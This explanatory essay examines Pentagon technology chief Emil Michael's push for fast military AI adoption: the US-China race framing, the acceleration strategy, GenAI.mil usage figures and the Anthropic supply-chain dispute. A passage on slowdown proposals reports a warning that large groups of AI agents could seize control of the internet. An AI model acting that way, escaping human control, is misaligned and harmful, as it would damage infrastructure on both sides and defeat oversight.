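# Emil Michael on US-China AI competition and the pace of military AI adoption

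## Emil Michael's office and his case for speed

Emil Michael is the US Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. A former Uber executive with a law degree, he took office in May 2025, and the Pentagon's main AI office has reported to him since August 2025. He argues that the United States is in a race with China over military AI. He believes American companies lead that race but the American military uses too little of what they build. He therefore wants the military to field commercial AI quickly and accept more risk.

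Some terms need explaining at the start. The Department of War is the Department of Defense. President Trump's Executive Order 14347, of 5 September 2025, gave the department the new name as a secondary title, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), and documents of the period use both. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Adoption means how widely and how deeply an organisation uses a technology, which is a separate matter from who invented it or who has the best version. A country can lead the world in models while its own army barely touches them. Alignment means how far an AI system does what its developers and users intend, so a badly aligned system can be very capable and still do the wrong thing. (Pentagon officials also speak of offices "aligned" under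 Michael, but that is a matter of organisation charts.)

### From Uber to the Pentagon

Michael helped build Tellme Networks, an automated phone service company, and later became chief operating officer of Klout, a social media analytics company. He was Uber's chief business officer from 2013 to 2017 and, according to the Department of War's official biography, *Emil Michael*, drove more than $20 billion of fundraising there. He also led Uber's expansion into Russia and China, and in 2014 he apologised after BuzzFeed reported his remarks about digging up dirt on journalists critical of the company, as Breaking Defense recalled in *Emil Michael, former Uber exec, confirmed as undersecretary for research and engineering* (2025).

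Michael had earlier been a White House Fellow and a special assistant to Defense Secretary Robert Gates, and in 2014 he joined the Defense Business Board, which advises the Pentagon on management. Trump chose him for the research post in December 2024. The Senate confirmed him on 14 May 2025 by 54 votes to 43, and he took office six days later.

Michael had already made much of his later argument to the Senate. In written testimony he called the department's culture "overly risk adverse" and promised to bring in private-sector practices for innovating quickly. At the hearing in March 2025 he said that Chinese hacking let Beijing catch up with American inventions at a fraction of the cost. He also wanted companies to bear more of the cost of their own failures, as the Department of War quoted in *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025).

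### What he controls

The research and engineering office had traditionally coordinated laboratories and overseen long-range science. Michael wanted a more hands-on role. At the Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (June 2026), he said that research matters only if it becomes "actual capabilities for warfighters", and that he wanted to be the department's "problem solver in chief" for technology.

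The most important change for AI came early, on 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) under Michael. Until then, its chief had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The CDAO dates from a December 2021 order and succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Its job is to set the department's policy on data and AI, build shared digital infrastructure and spread tools that work.

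Eleven days later Doug Beck, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), resigned, and Michael also became its acting head. Defense Secretary Ash Carter had set up DIU in 2015 to give the Pentagon quicker access to commercial technology. Michael said he would stay only until the department found a full-time director, and that DIU would remain independent and keep reporting to the Secretary, as Maher reported in *Pentagon tech chief says DIU will continue to report to SECDEF* (2025). Secretary Pete Hegseth named Owen West director in January 2026, but Michael stayed on in an acting role into the spring, until West could take over.

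In that same January, Hegseth put Michael in charge of what the department calls its innovation ecosystem. By May 2026, when Michael sent a House subcommittee his *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (2026), he could list six organisations under him:

- The CDAO handles data and AI across the department.
- DIU brings in commercial technology, often from start-ups, through fast contracts.
- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research too hard and too uncertain for a business to attempt.
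- The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO) works on new operational concepts, that is, new ways for forces to fight.
- The Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies in supply chains that the military depends on. It has more than $200 billion in lending authority, and had made a little over $2 billion in loans and conditional commitments in the previous year.
- The Test Resource Management Center looks after the infrastructure for testing weapons.

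Michael has more control over some of these six than others. The January memorandum, the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), let the directors of DIU and SCO keep their own relationships with the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, described Michael's role as giving the two offices administrative support and resources and steering their work towards the department's priorities. At the Hudson Institute, Michael went further than the memorandum does on DIU and SCO. He described the CDAO, DIU and SCO as all "inside of R&E" and defended the idea that their heads need not report higher up.

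Emil Michael does not run the reform of how the department buys weapons, which is led by another under secretary, Michael Duffey. The armed services also have their own programmes, and Congress decides the funding.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Joint AI Center, thought the force would take putting the AI office under a research chief as a sign that AI "isn't a priority". The Congressional Research Service called the move "an effective demotion". *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, a commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that if adoption will decide the military AI race, it is odd to house AI in the research and development office, as though it were still a research project.

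Michael's main reply is that he can give each organisation more attention than the Secretary can. He told the Hudson audience that the Secretary has 55 people reporting to him, while he himself can concentrate on six organisations and take their business to the Secretary, whom he sees every day. In August 2025, soon after the move, he had also argued that a larger organisation would have the "muscle" to strike bigger partnerships with outside AI companies.

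This is a reasonable point about management, since reporting to a senior official helps an office little if that official has no time for it. But Michael gave no figures when he said the offices are happier and better funded under him, and he was speaking for people who now work for him. The critics can also point to DIU, which had reported to the research and engineering office once before. Senior officials reportedly found that this "impeded its influence", and Congress then required by law that DIU's director report directly to the Secretary. The CDAO has no such protection in the January arrangement, so its standing depends a good deal on Michael's own.

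### From fourteen priorities to six

Michael's first large decision was to shorten a list. The department publishes a set of "critical technology areas", which tells its own staff and outside companies what it most wants to develop. Heidi Shyu, his predecessor under President Biden, had raised the number from 11 to 14, and the result ran from microelectronics and space to human-machine interfaces, renewable energy and next-generation wireless. In August 2025 Michael said he would cut it. On 17 November he announced the new list in a video, covered in Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics* (2025):

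- applied artificial intelligence, from back-office work to combat;
- biomanufacturing, which uses engineered organisms to make materials such as lubricants and coatings;
- contested logistics, or keeping forces supplied while an enemy attacks the supply lines;
- quantum and battlefield information dominance, which covers navigation and communication under jamming;
- scaled directed energy, meaning lasers and microwave weapons in quantity;
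- scaled hypersonics, meaning mass production of missiles that fly at five times the speed of sound or more.

His main reason was focus. "Fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all," he said in the video. He told reporters in August that each new chief had added areas without removing any, so the word "critical" had lost its force and staff could not tell what to work on first. He also wanted to show industry more clearly where the department would put its effort.

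Michael's other reason was that he wanted results sooner. The old areas came with roadmaps, and he wanted "sprints", short projects that would give troops something they could use within two or three years. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to trim list of critical technology areas*, he said he wanted DARPA to keep the long-term inventions, universities to keep the basic research, and his own office to work on things that were nearly ready.

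How he picked the six is a little less clear. In his House testimony, Michael described a "data-driven and threat-informed analysis" done with the armed services and the intelligence agencies. But one of his officials, Trevor Tiedeman, had told Breaking Defense in November that the three criteria were whether an area matched Hegseth's priorities, suited sprints, and needed coordination by an under secretary. None of these directly concerns what an adversary is doing. Both accounts can be true, but Tiedeman's criteria favour technologies that can show results soon, which gives a strong advantage to AI that companies already sell.

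The cut from fourteen areas to six was also less severe than it looks. Michael merged several old areas, so that quantum, wireless and sensing now share a heading. He kept the officials who had led the fourteen, and he told senators in May 2026 that space and microelectronics would still get funding. But the new list gave AI a higher priority. Michael replaced "trusted AI and autonomy" on Shyu's list with "applied AI", which fairly describes the emphasis he wanted. In the memorandum of 13 November that set out the six areas, he wrote that the department must become "AI-First", a phrase that the University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy* (2025) traces to the president's AI Action Plan.

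### What he said AI was for

Michael gave an early public account of his plans for AI on 27 August 2025, two days after Beck's resignation, in a keynote to the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade body for defence companies. Vergun (2025), in *DOD Official Says AI, Other Innovations Will Transform Future Warfighting*, summarised the speech for the department. Michael said AI could help troops in a conflict understand what was happening around them and what tactics an enemy might use, and so make better decisions. He called its uses endless and gave as examples inventing new materials, helping the department's employees and contractors, modelling and simulation, and Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system.

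Much of that is office and engineering work, as were the uses he described to reporters afterwards. Breaking Defense's *DoD R&E chief says Pentagon will trim 'critical technology' list* (2025) reports him saying that people had ChatGPT or Grok on their phones and kept finding new uses for them. He asked reporters to imagine the same thing across the department's 3 million military and civilian staff and perhaps 10 million workers at its suppliers. He called AI the "biggest opportunity" the department had to embrace. He estimated that private industry was putting $200 billion to $300 billion a year into AI, and said the department could draw on that "latent capability" without paying for it again.

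By December, Michael had a more orderly and more military scheme for using AI. On a Reagan National Defense Forum panel, *Deterrence by Design* (Reagan Foundation, 2025), he described three layers of use: enterprise, for the paperwork of any big organisation; intelligence, for combining and analysing what the agencies collect; and warfighting, for logistics, simulation and targeting. He said getting AI into all three would be his "number one priority" for the rest of his term.

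### The argument in four premises

Taken together, Michael's speeches and testimony amount to an argument with four premises:

1. China is America's main rival in AI and, though behind, could catch up.
2. Military advantage goes to the force that puts AI to use fastest.
3. Commercial models are the quickest way to get AI into use, because private companies have already paid to build them.
4. The department should therefore accept a greater risk of error in exchange for speed.

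He made the case about China most directly at the Reagan forum, where he said that the four leading AI companies were all American but that Beijing could still close the gap. On the same panel, he said the department was "vastly under utilizing" AI compared with the general public. It had made little progress with AI in eight years, he said, and was now trying to do more than that in eight months. Another panellist, Horacio Rozanski, who runs the consulting firm Booz Allen, distinguished more sharply than Michael did between having the best technology, getting the most adoption around the world, and applying AI best to national security. Michael thinks America is winning on technology, and his worry about the department concerns the application of AI to national security.

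At the Hudson Institute, Michael was asked how outside innovation changes his office's job. He said the department was not going to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its own frontier model, so it had to work with the companies that make such models. GenAI.mil, the platform that has given staff access to commercial models since December 2025, follows from that choice.

Michael uses the word "risk" for more than one thing. In the August speech, he asked industry to share risk with the department and said that speed and invention follow when both sides can take more risks. There he was mainly talking about financial risk, or who pays when a project fails. Another kind of risk is that a model gives a commander a wrong answer, and the person who bears it may be a soldier or a civilian with no part in the contract. Hegseth's AI acceleration strategy of January 2026, which Michael supports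 and helps run, addresses this second kind directly, weighing imperfect alignment against the danger of moving too slowly.

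## What he means by a race with China

A "race" with China over AI can mean at least three contests, and a country can win one while losing another:

- invention, or who has the best models and the most advanced chips;
- adoption, or who uses AI most widely, at home and around the world;
- military advantage, or who fights better because of AI.

Horacio Rozanski divided the race in nearly this way at the Reagan forum. Michael and others in Washington tend to treat the contests as one. At Michael's confirmation hearing in March 2025, two senators disagreed on whether America was ahead. *To Consider the Nominations of* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's official record, shows that Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, wanted the country to "regain technological superiority" over its adversaries, starting with China. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat, wanted it to "maintain our technological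 lead".

Michael's written answers for that hearing, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Emil Michael*, contain little on Chinese AI because none of the questions was specifically about it. His worry at that stage was about Chinese science in general. He wrote that China was speeding up its research through lower labour costs and "shortcuts through intellectual property theft", and that its spending on basic research was growing faster than the Pentagon's. On AI, he promised to learn how to "safely deploy" it to the maximum extent.

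### The lead in models and chips

Michael was more specific on 6 December 2025, when the moderator of the Reagan panel asked whether the United States still had the edge in AI. According to the Reagan Foundation transcript, he said it did. American companies were the most innovative in the world "by a long shot", American chips were the most advanced, and the administration was removing obstacles to new data centres and power supplies. He then gave several ways in which China could catch up:

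- Chinese developers distil American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of better ones.
- The government can make AI a national priority and dictate it from the top.
- China can join up its data sets faster than the United States can.
- Huawei is developing chips that may approach Nvidia's.
- China has many more people to put on AI research.

Most of this concerns invention, though orders from the top and joined-up data could also help an army use AI.

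Distillation matters most for Michael's plans. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model to imitate its answers, without needing to steal the strong model itself. Elbaum (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can copy a good deal from the publicly released models on which the Pentagon's systems rest, without breaking into those systems. If so, buying commercial AI gets the Pentagon good models quickly, but not ones that are hard for China to imitate.

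Michael treats chips as one factor among several, while the AI company Anthropic ranks them first. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies had a substantial lead in compute, the processing power needed to train and run models. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in keeping chips from them, but it agrees with Michael that the US leads in chips even though it has fought his department over limits on military use.

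By June 2026 Michael had added electricity to the list. He said at the Hudson Institute that China has worse chips but plenty of power and "a lot of will", and that nobody there can stop a data centre from being built. He feared that power shortages and local opposition would hold America back.

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, a real gap but hardly "a long shot". Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, reported for the Associated Press that Chinese models are often cheaper to use and, by some measures, just as capable. So Michael is right about who leads but probably overstated the distance. His warning that China could catch up has held up well.

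A lead of a few months can still be valuable, and Michael's best example is cyber security. He told the Hudson audience that American laboratories were first to build models that are very good at finding software weaknesses, so American organisations have a chance to repair their networks before an adversary has the same tool.

### Who uses AI most widely

Michael has said much less about adoption around the world, where China's position is stronger. Rozanski told the Reagan audience that developers had built more new models on Alibaba's Qwen than on any other model. Some of those developers were in Silicon Valley, and he said they chose Qwen because it was cheaper, not because it was better. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, discussed the dangers of China dominating the "global AI stack" (the chips, models and services that other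 countries build on).

This contest is mostly about trade and influence. Winning it would give Chinese companies customers, income and a say in technical standards, but it wouldn't directly give China a better army. Michael complains about adoption at a single American employer, the Department of War.

### Military advantage

Two days after the Reagan panel, Michael spoke to military reporters at the Defense Writers Group. The administration had just published a National Security Strategy that put the Western Hemisphere first. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon technology chief focused on far powers while administration prioritizes western hemisphere* noted that the strategy did not describe China as the "pacing challenge", the rival whose abilities set the standard for American forces. Michael said that China was still the pacing challenge. He argued that American forces already had what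 they needed for operations in the Caribbean, so his office should work on the harder problem.

In Michael's account in Breaking Defense's *China threat still drives Pentagon R&E despite counternarcotics focus*, AI is one weapon among several and China's main strength is manufacturing. He says China has carried out "the most significant military buildup in all of history" over the past 10 to 15 years. He thinks sending aircraft carriers into the Taiwan Strait is "probably" not advisable, and wants drones, hypersonic missiles, directed energy and AI instead. He also says China is trying to catch up in advanced chips and already dominates the supply of batteries, small motors and other parts for drones.

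In January 2026, Michael returned to the size of the buildup. It is certainly large, but the historical claim is hard to defend. The United States raised defence spending from under 2% of national income in 1940 to more than a third by 1944. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who sat beside Michael on the Reagan panel, reminded the audience that America had built 18,000 ships in 1943. China also spends less than the United States today. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 2024 military spending at $997 billion for the United States and $314 billion for China. The dollar figures understate what China gets, since wages and many weapons cost less there. China can also concentrate on its own region, while American forces are spread around the world. It would be fairer to say that China's buildup is the largest of recent decades, and that it matters more around Taiwan than the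 totals suggest.

#### Does China follow "no rules"?

Michael's best-known line about Chinese conduct, that the adversary "has no rules on this, none", referred specifically to cyber attacks by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He said it during the Reagan panel, where he also mentioned an attack involving one of America's "national champion" AI companies. He probably meant the one Anthropic had announced a few weeks earlier, in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. That attack is decent evidence that China will use AI for espionage, but it is little help in judging how Chinese officers use AI to command troops or choose targets.

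In June 2026, Michael told the Hudson audience that Chinese leaders "might use AI to substitute for human judgment" because they did not trust the people in their chain of command. He noted that many Chinese generals had lost their posts over corruption and other charges. The United States, he said, would instead use AI to help people decide. He gave a motive but no example of China doing this. The same distrust could also make leaders obsessed with control reluctant to hand decisions to a system whose reasoning they can't check.

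Some evidence supports that second reading. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Chinese defence experts worried about poor data, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust, and many thought their forces were behind America's. The articles are old by the standards of AI, and experts who want funding have a reason to complain, but they suggest that China's military still cares about errors. China has also publicly accepted at least one limit. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is hard to verify and it would be naive to rely on it, but "no rules" is too strong a description of Chinese policy.

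Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads US forces in the Indo-Pacific and would have to fight a war with China, gave a more mixed picture than Michael did. He also said at the Reagan forum that potential adversaries have "no guardrails", but he was "satisfied" with his command's AI tools and was working on getting everyone to use them. He was dissatisfied with the wider balance of forces. He expected to win a war but worried about how many people and weapons would be lost. Faster adoption of AI might reduce those losses, but more ships and missiles would too.

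### Does technology now come first?

In August 2026 Michael gave the race a broader meaning. He argued that military power came first in the 20th century, but that technological dominance now produces economic and military dominance. If he is right, a country that lost the lead in AI would probably lose its economic and military lead too.

He has a point about where inventions come from. Paparo recalled on the Reagan panel that email grew out of a DARPA project, and that people long expected the military to lead American innovation. Today private companies build the best AI, and the armed forces buy it.

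But the history doesn't fit the argument neatly. The United States had the world's largest economy decades before it had a leading army, and it won the Second World War in large part by turning car plants and shipyards over to weapons production. In that case, economic strength preceded military strength long before AI.

Invention also leads to power less reliably than Michael suggests. Political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries have risen more by spreading broadly useful technologies through their whole economies than by inventing them first. Ding's argument concerns economic power, but armies seem to face a similar problem. Neither side in the Ukraine war, which Michael often cites, leads the world in technology, but both have quickly learned to make and use cheap drones in huge numbers.

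The best evidence against the August argument may be Michael's own complaint about the Pentagon. If technological dominance reliably produced military dominance, the country with the best AI companies would not have a military that was "vastly under utilizing" AI. Even when a country leads in technology, its army still has to buy it, train people on it and change how it fights. This supports Michael's programme of adoption much more strongly than it supports treating every month of the lead in models as decisive.

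### The case against a slowdown agreement

The size and value of the lead became a practical question in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. He warned that unless researchers agreed to slow their work, large groups of AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six to twelve months. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

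Amodei thought a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he wanted the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Yet he accepted that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

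Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the first part by saying that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt its governance, Castillo and Chan reported. President Trump was not keen to slow down either. He said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He and Xi were due to discuss AI governance at a meeting on 24 September.

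Michael's case against an agreement that month had a simple structure:

1. The United States leads in AI.
2. A treaty to slow AI down would slow the leader.
3. So the country in second place would gain.

America does lead in models and chips, as Michael's argument assumes. His argument holds against a treaty that sets a ceiling no model may pass, but not against one that slows both countries equally, provided both obey it. Suppose America is six months ahead and both countries agree to work at half speed. China would then need twelve months to reach the point where America is today, so America's lead would double. Under a ceiling, America would reach the limit first and stop, and China would catch up six months later.

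His claims about distillation further complicate the idea of a race. If Chinese developers advance partly by copying American models, slower American progress would give them less to copy. They could still catch up while America waited, but they would find it harder to take the lead.

Cheating is the more serious objection. If American companies obeyed a treaty and Chinese ones did not, China would gain in the way Michael fears, and someone who thinks China follows no rules will expect this. The Pentagon's top AI officer, who heads the CDAO under Michael, made a similar point later that month. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) quotes him calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach to demands for a slowdown. That's a good answer to anyone who wants America to stop alone, but Amodei wanted cooperation with China, and a treaty that binds both countries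 is unilateral only if one of them breaks it. So a lot depends on whether each country can check what the other is doing.

#### When the leader gains from limits

Michael's argument also assumes that all that matters is which country is ahead. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin explained the flaw in this assumption in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that enemies can both gain from limiting their weapons, because both would lose from a war that neither wants. The same reasoning applies to AI if the danger is shared. If Amodei is right that AI agents could take over the internet, a takeover would harm American and Chinese banks and hospitals alike, whoever built the agents. The leading country may even have more to lose, since it is likely to develop the dangerous systems first.

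Some Chinese officials appear to see a danger too. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". That makes talks less hopeless than Michael's argument implies, though it doesn't mean that China would let inspectors into its data centres, and "security" may well include the security of the Communist Party.

IFP proposes that the US government use its bilateral AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. A shorter version, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also recommends extending the American lead, which would allow more time to manage the risks and give American negotiators more leverage. One can therefore agree with Michael that the lead matters and still want to negotiate.

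Michael does recognise that advanced AI is dangerous. At the Hudson Institute he noted that the laboratories themselves called their newest models "cyber nuclear weapons", and he wanted "some mutually assured destruction" in cyberspace, so that attackers would expect retaliation. Deterrence works on governments because they have something to lose, but it would not stop AI agents that no government controls, which is the case Amodei had in mind. Deterrence also doesn't rule out arms treaties, since the two superpowers had both during the Cold War.

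He is also willing to let the government restrain American companies. In October 2026, as a member of Trump's task force on superintelligence, he vowed to use export controls and other powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such controls could also slow the leader, so he can't be objecting to every measure that slows American companies. He seems to object mainly to limits that depend on trusting China.

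### Ahead and in a hurry

Michael argues that America must hurry because, although it leads in inventing AI, it lags in military use. The two claims are consistent, since staying ahead longer won't help the military if it never adopts what the laboratories make.

When Michael told the Reagan audience that the department underused AI, he was comparing it with the American public. That comparison shows that the department could do more. To show that it is losing a race with China, he would need to compare it with the Chinese military, and he has offered much less on that. At Hudson he said that "we certainly know the adversaries are using AI", without saying how much or how well. He may have seen intelligence that he can't discuss, but nobody has publicly shown that the American military is behind China's in using AI, only that it is behind American offices.

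Michael conceded in June 2026 that because America has the best AI, it has "a little bit more decision space" and can bring AI in at a more reasonable pace than if it had to fight tonight. In a major conflict over Taiwan, he said, it would use AI "much differently" and could take far more risk. This position is more careful than the word "race" suggests, and it leaves a good deal of room for testing in peacetime. It also gives the department a reason to start early, because troops who first use a new system during a war will have little time to learn where it fails.

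## Buying commercial AI and fielding it quickly

To start using AI early, the Pentagon has to buy it early, and Michael thinks it buys technology badly. American companies made enormous progress with AI over eight years, while the department, by his account, made little.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules developed around ships and aircraft. Officials write a detailed specification and start planning the budget about two years before they can spend it. An aircraft carrier is still useful if it arrives late, but a language model chosen two years ago is obsolete. Small companies can also run out of money while officials decide. Michael told the House subcommittee in May 2026 that many of them had seen the department as an "impenetrable bureaucracy", and he promised them quicker decisions.

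Duffey is responsible for purchasing reform as a whole, and Michael's own tools are smaller. One is the APFIT fund, which helps new products that already work get into production and out to troops. It delivered more than $800 million across 32 projects in a year. The average of about $25 million per project is a lot for a start-up, but the total is less than a tenth of 1% of American military spending. Most of the extra speed therefore has to come from changing how the rest of the department behaves, which the AI acceleration strategy is meant to do.

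"Speed defines victory in the AI era," Michael said when the department announced the strategy on 12 January 2026. Hegseth, who signed it, wrote that the military should "build on its lead over our adversaries in integrating this technology", a lead he dated to Trump's first term. Michael, however, has described eight years of little progress, a period that includes most of that term. Both men could be right if every military has made little progress, in which case the United States is hurrying to stay ahead rather than to catch up.

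### How the strategy is meant to work

The six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026) set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which are supposed to show quick results and build tools that other programmes can reuse:

- Swarm Forge brings elite combat units together with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
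- Ender's Foundry builds better simulations.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant is about deterrence, and its stated aim of "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" is the vaguest of the seven.
- GenAI.mil gives commercial models to all three million staff.
- Enterprise Agents works out how to use AI agents for office work.

Each project has a single leader, who shows progress to Michael and the Deputy Secretary every month. Hegseth wanted the first demonstrations, with real users, within six months, by 9 July 2026. He also told every armed service, command and agency to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the seven.

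The rest of the strategy is meant to change incentives. Hegseth told the CDAO to get the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release and to make this a main criterion when choosing suppliers. Offices tend to guard the data that models need, and officials could previously refuse requests for it with little consequence. An office that refuses a CDAO request now has seven days to justify itself to Michael, who can overrule it or take the matter to the Deputy Secretary, so refusing takes more work than agreeing.

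Money is the other incentive. The CDAO is to measure how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their mission, and the department will decide future funding mainly on those measures. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their budgets. Hegseth also gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the military use a supplier's AI for anything legal, whatever the supplier's own policy says. (Michael's office also got a board that can waive internal rules.)

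All of these dates have now passed. The monthly reports go only to Michael and the Deputy Secretary, so outsiders have little evidence about most of the seven projects, but they have more about the 30-day target. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's chatbot joined GenAI.mil on 31 August "after months of security testing". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, described the same rollout as expanding the platform beyond Google's Gemini, so most staff had relied on one company's models for almost nine months.

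A new supplier needs more checking than a new version from an existing supplier, so this doesn't prove that the department routinely misses its target. But Michael says the leading model changes "every month", or perhaps every week. If so, the department can give staff the best model only if it can add new suppliers quickly as well as update the models from those it has.

### What the GenAI.mil figures show

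GenAI.mil is the project with the most public results, and it has grown fast. It had 80,000 users at launch in December 2025, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026). By mid-May 2026 Michael was reporting 1.4 million unique users and 65 million prompts. At the start of July it had almost 1.7 million users, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). Graham reported that in September the head of the CDAO said more than 2 million people had used it in one week.

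The count of unique users includes everyone who has ever tried the platform, so it can only go up. (Constantin called the 1.5 million "daily" users, probably by mistake, given what Michael was counting a month earlier.) The weekly figure is much better evidence of adoption, because it means about two thirds of the department's staff used the platform within seven days. Michael called the adoption "arguably" the fastest and broadest of any advanced AI platform in the federal government's history, and he may well be right.

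Average use was light. Over five months, 1.4 million people sent 65 million prompts, which is about 46 each, or roughly two a week. Use has probably deepened since. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that a large minority of staff had become heavy users by September, though that would still be only about one in six of the people with access.

Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, help explain the gap. One pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and uses it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This official could not connect GenAI.mil to an inbox or other software, or build agents with it. The CDAO was already training sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July, so the tools are available to only some staff. Even so, the difference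 in speed suggests that adoption takes more than access to a good model.

The other official likes the platform and tells staff not to bring in any work they haven't put through AI at least once. That's a sensible way to make people learn, but it also shows a weakness in tying money to usage. A manager can double the number of prompts by giving an order, whether or not the work gets better. The strategy also calls for measures of mission impact, which are harder to collect but would be much more useful.

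Much of the military's use of AI so far has been for office work. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one example. Armies have a lot of paperwork, and officers who spend less time on it have more time to train. But writing reports to Congress faster does not make China's military easier to defeat.

### The exercise order

Michael's best example is closer to combat. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps needed an operations order, which sets out every unit's tasks, for an exercise set in Latin America. He told the House that such an order had historically taken six to nine months and run to more than 2,000 pages, with a team of technical writers working in place of hundreds of senior staff officers. Nine writers using GenAI.mil finished this one in six weeks.

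That is roughly four to six times faster. Michael didn't say how many writers the old method needed, so one can't calculate the labour saved. He also gave no measure of quality, such as how many mistakes reviewers found or whether the units in the exercise could follow the order.

Quality may not have suffered. If the new order was as long as the old ones, each writer was responsible for about seven pages per working day, which a careful person can check. The writers would have had much less chance to check the same order if they had produced it in an afternoon, and Michael wants to move in that direction.

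The same speed could help in a war. Under Army doctrine, commanders should use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to the units below them, so a staff that writes faster gives those units longer to prepare. But someone still has to read the order, and at two minutes a page, 2,000 pages take about 67 hours. A corps at war writes shorter orders for that reason, and it spends much of its time deciding what to do rather than typing it up.

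The Army could test this fairly cheaply because it already runs exercises in which corps staffs fight a simulated enemy. Two similar staffs could plan the same operation, one with GenAI.mil and one without, and umpires could score the plans, the errors and the result. A win for the staff with AI would be better evidence of military advantage than any number of users. The figures Michael cites show that the department can now spread a tool quickly, which is a real achievement because it could not do so before, but they do not yet show that the tool helps it fight.

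### The dispute with Anthropic

Buying AI from companies also makes the military depend on them. In December 2025 Michael called America's AI companies "crown jewels". Three months later he wrote the memorandum that Hegseth used to declare one of them, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk".

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and asked the company to allow all lawful uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for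 the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026. Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products.

Michael had a practical objection to the two limits. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception. Having to make that call during an attack would be a serious defect in a weapon. More broadly, he thinks the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Amodei agreed that military decisions belong to the government, but he didn't think this obliged a company to sell its product for uses it considered unsafe.

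He went further in his memorandum, writing that Anthropic could try to disable its model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". The evidence for this was poor. Anthropic showed, and the government did not rebut, that it can't alter or shut down a model installed on a military network. The company also can't see what users type into the model. Michael also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal decision, to say of a new contract draft that "we are very close here". It's hard to see why he would want a contract with a company he considered likely to sabotage its own model. On 27 August the judge set the designation aside and found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

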